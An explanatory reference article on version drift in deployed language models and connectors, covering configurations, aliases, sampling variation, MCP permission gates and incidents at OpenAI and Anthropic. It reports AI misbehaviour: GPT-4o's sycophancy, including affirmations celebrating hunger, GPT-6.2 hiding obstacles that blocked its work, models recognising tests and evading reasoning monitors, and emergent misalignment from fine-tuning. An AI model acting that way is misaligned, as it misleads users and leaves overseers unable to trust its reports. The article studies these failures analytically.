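# Version drift in deployed language models and connectors

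## What an evaluation covers and what can change afterwards

Version drift is a difference between the AI system that someone evaluated and the system now in use under the same name. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text) on their own servers and keep changing the models after release. Customers use a model over the internet, through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets one program call another). They have no copy of the model, so they cannot keep the old version when the company changes it.

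In March, a hypothetical insurer tests an assistant that answers questions about its policies. The assistant mentions the thirty-day deadline for claims whenever a tester asks about water damage, and the insurer puts it into service. In April, a customer asks the same question and the answer leaves out the deadline. Also in March, the insurer's IT administrator approves a connector, a link that lets an AI assistant use an outside service, so that staff can search their email with it. By April, the same connector can send email. What the connector can do has certainly changed, and what the assistant tends to write may have changed too.

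### One configuration on one date

People usually report a test under a product name: "we tested Claude", "we tested Gemini". The essay *Version Drift* argues that the real object of a test is a configuration, and that a change in any important part of it can alter the result while the name stays put. For the insurer's assistant, the parts might look like this:

| Part of the configuration | The insurer's entry |
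| --- | --- |
| Model release | One exact model identifier |
| Access route | The provider's API, not its chat app |
| Instructions | The system prompt (standing text placed before every conversation) and a template for questions |
| Generation settings | Temperature, maximum length, reasoning effort |
| Tools | None |
| Documents | The March edition of the policy wordings |
| Filters and output processing | The provider's safety filter; the insurer's own check for personal data |
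| Test and scoring | 200 questions, two human reviewers, a written marking guide |
| Date | 12 March |

The test and its scoring belong in the table because changing them can also change a result. If the insurer replaces its reviewers with an automated judge in April, the score may fall even though the assistant has not changed. This is not version drift, but nobody could tell that from the score alone.

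Most of the other rows describe the deployed system that people use, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt, filters, routing, serving software and tools. The provider controls some of these parts and the insurer controls others, so a change by either can make the March results out of date.

### The layers at which a system changes

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes made after release by where they happen. One of its layers, the model layer, consists of the weights. A provider can change the weights by further training, by distillation (training one model to imitate another) or by quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run). On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

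The system layer is what the provider puts around the weights: system prompts, safety classifiers that screen requests and answers, document retrieval, rules that route requests between models, the tools a model may use, and the serving software. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 3 February 2026 reports that GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on unchanged weights after OpenAI reworked its serving software.

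At the surface layer, what a person encounters depends on how they reach the model. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI gave API customers an updated link to the model then running as "Instant" in ChatGPT, but in the same notice recommended GPT-5.5 for production use. A developer who followed that advice and tested GPT-5.5 learned little about what people were getting in ChatGPT. Hosts also differ. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks.

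It is sometimes unclear whether an update changed a model's weights or the code around them. On 13 March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers the model can process, and told customers that some image tasks might improve. An encoder has learned weights of its own, but the bug may have been in the surrounding code. Either way, anyone who had tested GPT-5.4 on photographs the week before had tested a slightly different system from the one that ran after the fix.

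That fix was public, with a date and a model name. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Drift can also occur when a provider announces a change in full, because the customer's evaluation still describes the earlier system.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer a partial remedy through model names. A snapshot is a model identifier that the provider says refers to one fixed version. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. Developers have been able to call the alias `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. For most production applications,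 it recommends "stable" models instead, which it says "usually don't change".

The form of a model name doesn't reliably indicate whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated release of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has a single undated entry, `gpt-6-astra`, in its list of "snapshots and aliases". OpenAI's changelog uses the word "snapshot" for `chat-latest` in a notice that promises regular updates to the underlying model, although a name that works this way is usually called an alias.

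In June 2025, some customers wondered whether a cheaper o3 was still the same model. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, firmly assured them that the weights were the same and that a changed model would get a new API name (quoted in Willison, 2025). He named one exception, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which OpenAI presents as a name whose underlying model can change.

A model snapshot fixes only part of the deployed system, even when the provider leaves the snapshot unchanged as promised. Anthropic keeps the weights and configuration constant for the life of a model identifier, but it reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It tells customers that if a model starts to behave differently under the same identifier, the most likely cause is an update to this surrounding infrastructure.

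The input can also change. In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes tests that needed a fixed date. The developer told several models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. When asked for the date, the snapshot `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` gave that one, but the snapshot `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` gave the actual date, 12 February. The developer's explanation is that OpenAI adds the current date to the prompt. If so, the input to this fixed model changes daily, and so does any test that depends on the date.

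### Why the same request can get different answers with no update

Before the insurer blames an update for the missing deadline, it has to allow for ordinary variation. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

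It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature, $T$, makes the draw more random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The leading token has a probability of 0.637 at $T=1$, 0.869 at $T=0.5$ and 0.453 at $T=2$. These scores imply that two identical requests would draw different tokens at this step about 53% of the time at $T=1$ and about 24% of the time at $T=0.5$.

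Each token the model chooses becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one, so an early difference affects later tokens. When the model operates software, that difference can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support system in which a few tokens determine whether the program looks up an order or escalates a refund dispute to a person.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, since the software then always takes the top-scoring token, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in the last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one scores higher. The usual explanation for why the order of the sums varies was that the many parallel units of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Horace He proposed batching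 as the main cause instead, writing on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, and Willison (2025) found the argument convincing. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server groups its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

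In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much hardware and batch size can change a model's output. They ran four small open models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. In one pair of runs, the answers to the same question diverged at a word where two options were nearly tied. One set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups in the 16-bit number format that such models commonly use, but the spread vanished with 32-bit arithmetic.

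The nine-point spread is their most extreme result. That competition has only thirty problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a larger mathematics test, the same model's spread was about one point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of how token probabilities shift between GPUs and batch sizes, found that the shifts can noticeably alter the text when the temperature is above zero. It also found that gaps in benchmark scores between models more likely come from real differences in the models' probabilities or the length of their answers than from these shifts.

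The one April answer therefore doesn't show that the system changed. Suppose the assistant had always left out the deadline in 1% of its answers. Even without an update, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred customers who ask about water damage gets an answer without it. *Version Drift* uses nearly the same example, in which one omission in a hundred runs may be a rare fault of a stable system, while forty in a hundred after an update point to a real change. To distinguish a rare fault from a real change, the insurer needs repeated runs, archived answers from March and, for less obvious shifts, a statistical test. Likewise, one unchanged answer doesn't show that the system is the same.

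### How a connector gets its power

The email connector involves much less guesswork, because explicit lists and permissions determine what it can do. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools on a server. A tool is one operation that the connector offers the model, such as searching email. A write tool creates, changes, sends or deletes something in the outside service.

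The AI application first requests a list of tools from the connector's server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which the application passes to the model along with the user's request. The model cannot access the mailbox directly. It produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends that to the server. In the sample call in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), the tool is `get_weather` and the input is "New York".

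Suppose an employee of the insurer asks the assistant to email a settlement offer to a customer, and the connector has a tool named `send_mail` for the purpose. Four gates stand between the request and the customer's inbox:

- The connector's server has to list `send_mail`.
- The email service has to have granted the connector the right scope. A scope is a named permission, and services can grant reading and sending separately.
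- The insurer's administrator has to have enabled the tool for staff.
- The employee has to approve the call when the application shows it.

One closed gate is enough to stop the email:

| Server lists the tool | Sending scope granted | Administrator enabled it | User approves the call | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Yes | – | The model has no such tool to call |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | The email service refuses |
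| Yes | Yes | No | – | The application withholds the tool |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The application drops the call |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The customer receives the email |

The danger comes from gates that somebody left open when they seemed to make no difference. In the first row, for example, the administrator may have accepted a broad scope in March because the connector could only search at the time, and ticked a box that enables all of its tools, present and future. Once the server adds `send_mail`, the employee's approval is the only gate left.

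MCP supports that last gate only moderately. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but does not prescribe how an application must ask for approval. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) has also let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive. An application could use these labels to decide when to ask, but the server's operator writes them, and the standard requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

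A server's list of tools may change at any time. Servers that support change notices should send one when it does, but under the protocol version released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an application receives these notices only if it has subscribed to them. The same version lets applications store the list for a period the server suggests. An application may therefore learn of a new tool late, and nothing in the exchange requires it to tell the administrator. Some platforms give administrators controls. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI added functions for managing permissions on the tools it hosts for API customers.

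### What a system tends to do and what it is able to do

The gates make it possible to state the difference between the insurer's two troubles exactly. Let $L$, $S$ and $A$ each be 1 if the server lists the sending tool, the email service has granted the scope and the administrator has enabled the tool, and 0 if not. Let $p_{\text{call}}$ be the probability that the model tries to send an email in a given conversation when it has the tool, and $p_{\text{approve}}$ the probability that the user then agrees. The probability that an email goes out is

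$$P(\text{sent}) = L \cdot S \cdot A \cdot p_{\text{call}} \cdot p_{\text{approve}}$$

A behaviour change alters a probability, such as $p_{\text{call}}$ or the chance that an answer mentions a deadline. A new snapshot, a reworded system prompt or a different safety filter can all cause one. A capability expansion turns the last remaining 0 among $L$, $S$ and $A$ into a 1. ("Capability" here means what the system can do in the outside service, whereas AI researchers often use the word for a model's skill.) Even a badly behaved model can't send email through the connector until all three are 1, but after that even a well-behaved model can send one by mistake. If the model wrongly tries to send an email in one conversation in a thousand, and users approve half of those attempts without reading them, 10,000 conversations a month will produce about five unintended emails, even though the model's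 weights are the same as in March.

The two kinds of change also call for different checks. The insurer has to sample many answers and compare rates to find a change in behaviour, but it can find a new ability by comparing the current tools, scopes and settings with the ones it approved. A single new entry is enough to show a new ability. The insurer will often need to do both checks, because the application adds the description of a new tool to the text the model works from, and that can change the model's answers on tasks unrelated to email.

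However, the insurer cannot estimate $p_{\text{call}}$ by comparing the lists. Its March tests ran without a sending tool, so they provide no estimate of how often the model would misuse one.

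## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from two accounts OpenAI published, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the much longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

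### Three systems in five days

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected users to notice little, so it didn't announce the update proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

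Someone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the rollout, the Saturday after it and early the following Monday would have tested three different systems under the same name. The Wednesday results applied to the service again by Tuesday night, but only because OpenAI had reversed the change.

Excessive praise was the update's mildest problem. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an exchange reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

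### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT between the model's launch in May 2024 and the second account a year later. Each involved new post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

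The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

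In its first account, OpenAI blamed only an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI was also more careful about causes in the second, calling its explanation an early assessment and writing only that each change may have played a part. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that confirms it, such as a training run with one of the changes left out to show how much that change mattered.

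### How harmless changes can add up

A small calculation shows how changes that pass their tests individually can fail when combined. The numbers are invented because OpenAI's accounts don't include the real ratings or weights.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a shop that has no customers. One possible answer is candid about the risk and the other cheers the user on. The primary reward signal rates the candid answer 0.8 and the cheerful one 0.5. The thumbs signal, which predicts what users will click, rates them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, the candid answer's lead is

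$$\Delta = (1-w)(0.8-0.5) - w(0.9-0.4) = 0.3 - 0.8w$$

The candid answer stays ahead as long as $w$ is below 0.375. OpenAI's engineers could therefore give the thumbs signal a weight of 0.3, test the result and find nothing wrong. Now suppose another team changes the training data, which cuts the candid answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.3 to 0.2. That change also looks harmless when tested alone.

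| Change to training | Candid answer's lead |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 |
| Thumbs signal with weight 0.3 | 0.06 |
| New data | 0.20 |
| Both | −0.01 |

With both changes, the cheerful answer scores 0.01 higher. This small lead adds up because reinforcement learning repeats the comparison over many prompts, each time making the higher-rated kind of answer a little more likely.

A candid answer and an uncritically encouraging one can both pass tests that check only whether an answer is on topic, factually correct and free of prohibited content, so the scores stay level as the model becomes less candid. Only a test that scores candour towards people who want encouragement would detect the change.

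### Side effects in fine-tuning experiments

Researchers have produced side effects of this kind deliberately. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to each of two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 and counted the share that received the worst grade. Then they fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers with no requests for harmful help, and repeated the test. The share of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama.

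In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found an even less predictable effect, this time in GPT-4o itself. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so its content alone can't explain the change.

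The two experiments show that training aimed at one behaviour can shift another by tens of percentage points. Both teams found the shift by testing for a behaviour they hadn't trained for. Neither experiment reproduces the April update, because both used example answers instead of reward signals.

### What the checks found before launch

OpenAI had checked the April model in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, "generally looked good". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users seemed to like it.

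OpenAI also has experts on model behaviour who spend a good deal of time talking to each new model. Some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some were more worried about the model's changed tone and style.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, rather than with users such as an anxious person asking for reassurance. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, and was extending its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception. However, it used the hallucination and deception results mainly to track progress, and they rarely blocked a release.

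OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged the behaviour, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work wasn't yet part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores and satisfied trial users because a few experts felt uneasy. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and a week later it said this was the wrong call.

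### Missing test or overruled warning?

OpenAI's account supports two explanations for the launch. Its evaluations may have been too incomplete to reveal the problem, or the company may have overruled a warning.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI's evaluations were incomplete. No test measured sycophancy, and the experts' remarks were too vague to reveal it. But a sycophancy test might not have prevented the launch under the rules of the time. If OpenAI had treated a bad score as it treated deception results, it would have recorded the score and could still have launched the update.

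According to OpenAI's own description of the decision, it considered the experts' doubts but overruled them because of the user data. That may have been reasonable at the time if experts often feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, since always deferring to them would then block many good releases. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens.

Some more invented numbers show where the reasoning could go wrong. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and experts express unease about 80% of those updates and 30% of the sound ones. When they are uneasy, the chance of a serious problem is

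$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 23\%$$

Next, the A/B test comes back positive. If 80% of sound updates but only 20% of bad ones get a positive result, the chance of a serious problem drops from 23% to about 7%, and launching is much easier to defend. But if users like a sycophantic model as much as a sound one, the positive result is no evidence, and the chance stays at 23%.

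The April A/B test was probably close to that second case. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. The result was therefore a poor reason to dismiss the experts, whose judgement didn't depend on the thumbs data.

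Both explanations are partly right, and they depend on each other. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the only warning was vague, and OpenAI overrode it because it trusted an A/B test that couldn't show whether the warning was right. Adding a sycophancy test fixes the first problem only for sycophancy. If the next unwanted behaviour also has no test, the outcome will depend on how much weight the company gives to people who can't yet say exactly what is wrong.

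### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In the second account, OpenAI promised changes that address both problems. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and improve its offline tests and A/B experiments. It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce updates to the models in ChatGPT, even subtle ones, and explain their known limitations.

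Within months, OpenAI had a test for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* of August 2025 reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also begun to use a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This addresses sycophancy directly, but it may repeat the April problem. If the scorer used in training resembles the one used in testing, the model may learn to score well while remaining sycophantic in ways that both scorers miss.

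The sycophancy score is harder to follow from there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has headings for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations, mental health and several kinds of deception, but no heading in its safety, health or alignment chapters mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it under another heading or without publishing the result.

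OpenAI now clearly discloses more about its smaller releases. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, users had only the thin release notes. In October 2026, the company published two safety reports on incremental releases, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on the 7th and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 26th. Both have sections on hallucinations and on deceiving users.

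Outsiders can hardly check the promise to block launches over bad behaviour, because they learn of a cancelled launch only if the company reports it. They can more easily examine a launch that goes ahead with a known regression, meaning a result worse than the previous version's. OpenAI published an example in November 2026.

### GPT-6.2 and the obstacles it left out

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which compares them with GPT-6 Astra. These models have new names, so developers who keep calling GPT-6 Astra aren't affected.

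On most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. However, the system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and in two tests the models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

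An omission like this can do more damage than an open failure. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example asks a model to summarise twelve claims files, and one won't open. If the model reports the problem, an employee can find the file, but if it presents a summary of the other eleven as complete, nobody knows that one is missing.

The most widely repeated figure for the regression is that Astra was "twice as likely" to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests, as reported by the technology site The New Stack and cited in Owen (2026), *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*. Owen points out that the headline doesn't name the model Astra is being compared with. The size of the problem also depends on the starting rate. An increase from 1% to 2% would add ten hidden failures per thousand blocked tasks, while an increase from 20% to 40% would add two hundred.

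OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Because this fix is in the system around the model, a developer who uses GPT-6.2 Astra through the API with different instructions would need to add similar ones and test whether they work there too.

Another regression was a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, one of the system card's seven main findings, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces with comments in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In response, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz considers this only a partial fix but credits the company for reporting the drop plainly.

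The level scores could hide a decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour. The model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested, and a model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz similarly argues that alignment tests become more misleading and the challenge harder as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. The inference is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it, since they would be the same if the model's behaviour in ordinary use had also stayed level.

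In earlier releases, such comparisons have sometimes favoured the older model and sometimes the newer one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal Codex tasks, OpenAI then found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests built from real work can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to write a question about, an advantage OpenAI lacked in April 2025. A person or a system still has to recognise the behaviour as a problem and flag it.

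For GPT-6.2, OpenAI had the kind of test it lacked in April 2025, and it launched the model despite a bad result. The launch didn't break the 2025 promise, which was to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, not to block every model that gets worse on one measure. OpenAI also had a partial remedy and told users about the problem. But the release shows that a bad test result doesn't always stop a launch.

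The 2025 list of possible reasons also included personality. When GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed to do more to make its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in later releases. Ten days after the launch, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described most user feedback on Astra as negative. The complaints were almost the reverse of those about GPT-4o, which had told people what they wanted to hear. Mowshowitz judged that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what users wanted it to do.

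## Serving faults at Anthropic and prompt changes at Grok

OpenAI had retrained GPT-4o before its behaviour changed in April 2025. A model can also start to behave differently without any change to its weights, if the software or instructions around it change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both had to explain such changes publicly. Anthropic's changes were mostly accidents that made a small share of answers worse for weeks. At xAI, a few lines of instructions led the chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in answers about baseball and, two months later, to praise Hitler.

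### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. On 17 September it published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in which it attributed the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models. Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose to save resources, but the company said it never does so because of demand, time of day or server load.

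| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Short requests went to servers meant for very long ones | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Very unlikely tokens got a high probability | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Anthropic gives none | Rollback on 2 September |
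| Compiler | The software sometimes lost the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 | Anthropic gives none | Rollback, then an exact method of ranking tokens |

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some ordinary requests to separate servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. These servers gave worse answers to the ordinary requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, sent many more requests to the same servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

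Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Sonnet 4 through another company's cloud. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corrected routing was in place on Anthropic's own platforms and on Vertex by 16 September, but the rollout on Bedrock was still under way when the postmortem appeared.

The router was also "sticky", meaning that after it sent one message in a conversation to the wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. Suppose that 1,000 users each send 50 messages and the router sends 0.8% of them, or 400 messages, to the wrong server. If it chose a server independently for each message, about 330 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. If it always sent a user's messages to the same server, eight users would get 50 bad answers each and the other 992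 would get none. Those eight would be certain that Claude had gotten worse, but almost nobody they asked would have seen the same problem.

The corrupted output was easier to notice. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which run on Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. After rolling back the change, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

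Anthropic's earliest notice covered only part of this. In the notice, which Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and attributed it to an update to the inference stack, the software that runs the model. Willison found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

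### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. After a Claude model computes a probability for every token, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents nonsensical choices. Each model runs across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange results to rank the tokens.

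In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The cause was rounding. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could switch some operations to 32 bits to save time.

As a simplified example of how a token can vanish this way, suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005. The 16-bit format can store numbers of this size only in steps of about 0.002, so both become 0.4004. One part of the program computes the highest probability at 32 bits as 0.4012. Another part then searches the 16-bit values for a token that reaches 0.4012 and finds none, so the program drops the most likely token.

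Anthropic put in a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), it replaced the workaround with new sampling code that dealt with the rounding problem itself. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software found the most likely tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

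The four-token example from earlier in this reference illustrates the damage. The tokens had probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 at a temperature of 1. If the most likely token disappears, the software draws from the other three, whose probabilities become 0.556, 0.391 and 0.053. The software can no longer pick the token it would have picked nearly two times in three, and the least likely token is almost three times as likely as before.

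The bug depended on factors unrelated to the prompt, such as which operations ran before it and whether a debugging tool was on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

To fix the problem permanently, Anthropic switched to an exact ranking method and did more of the arithmetic at 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency. This fix was itself a small version drift because it slightly changed which tokens near the threshold could be sampled. Anthropic told customers that in rare cases they might want to adjust their top-p setting.

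### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before a change reaches everyone. Its engineers also spot-check the change and release it to a small "canary" group first. None of these checks revealed the faults, and Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A fault of this size is hard to detect with a benchmark. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4 answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. Anthropic would need about 1.3 million fresh questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. Even in the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would need about 3,200 each time. The real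 drop may have been smaller, since Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error, for instance, usually gets an error message and can correct the line.

More test questions wouldn't have helped if the requests never passed through the faulty router. Anthropic runs regular evaluations, but after the incident it promised to run them continuously on its production systems. It gave the routing fault as an example of what this should catch.

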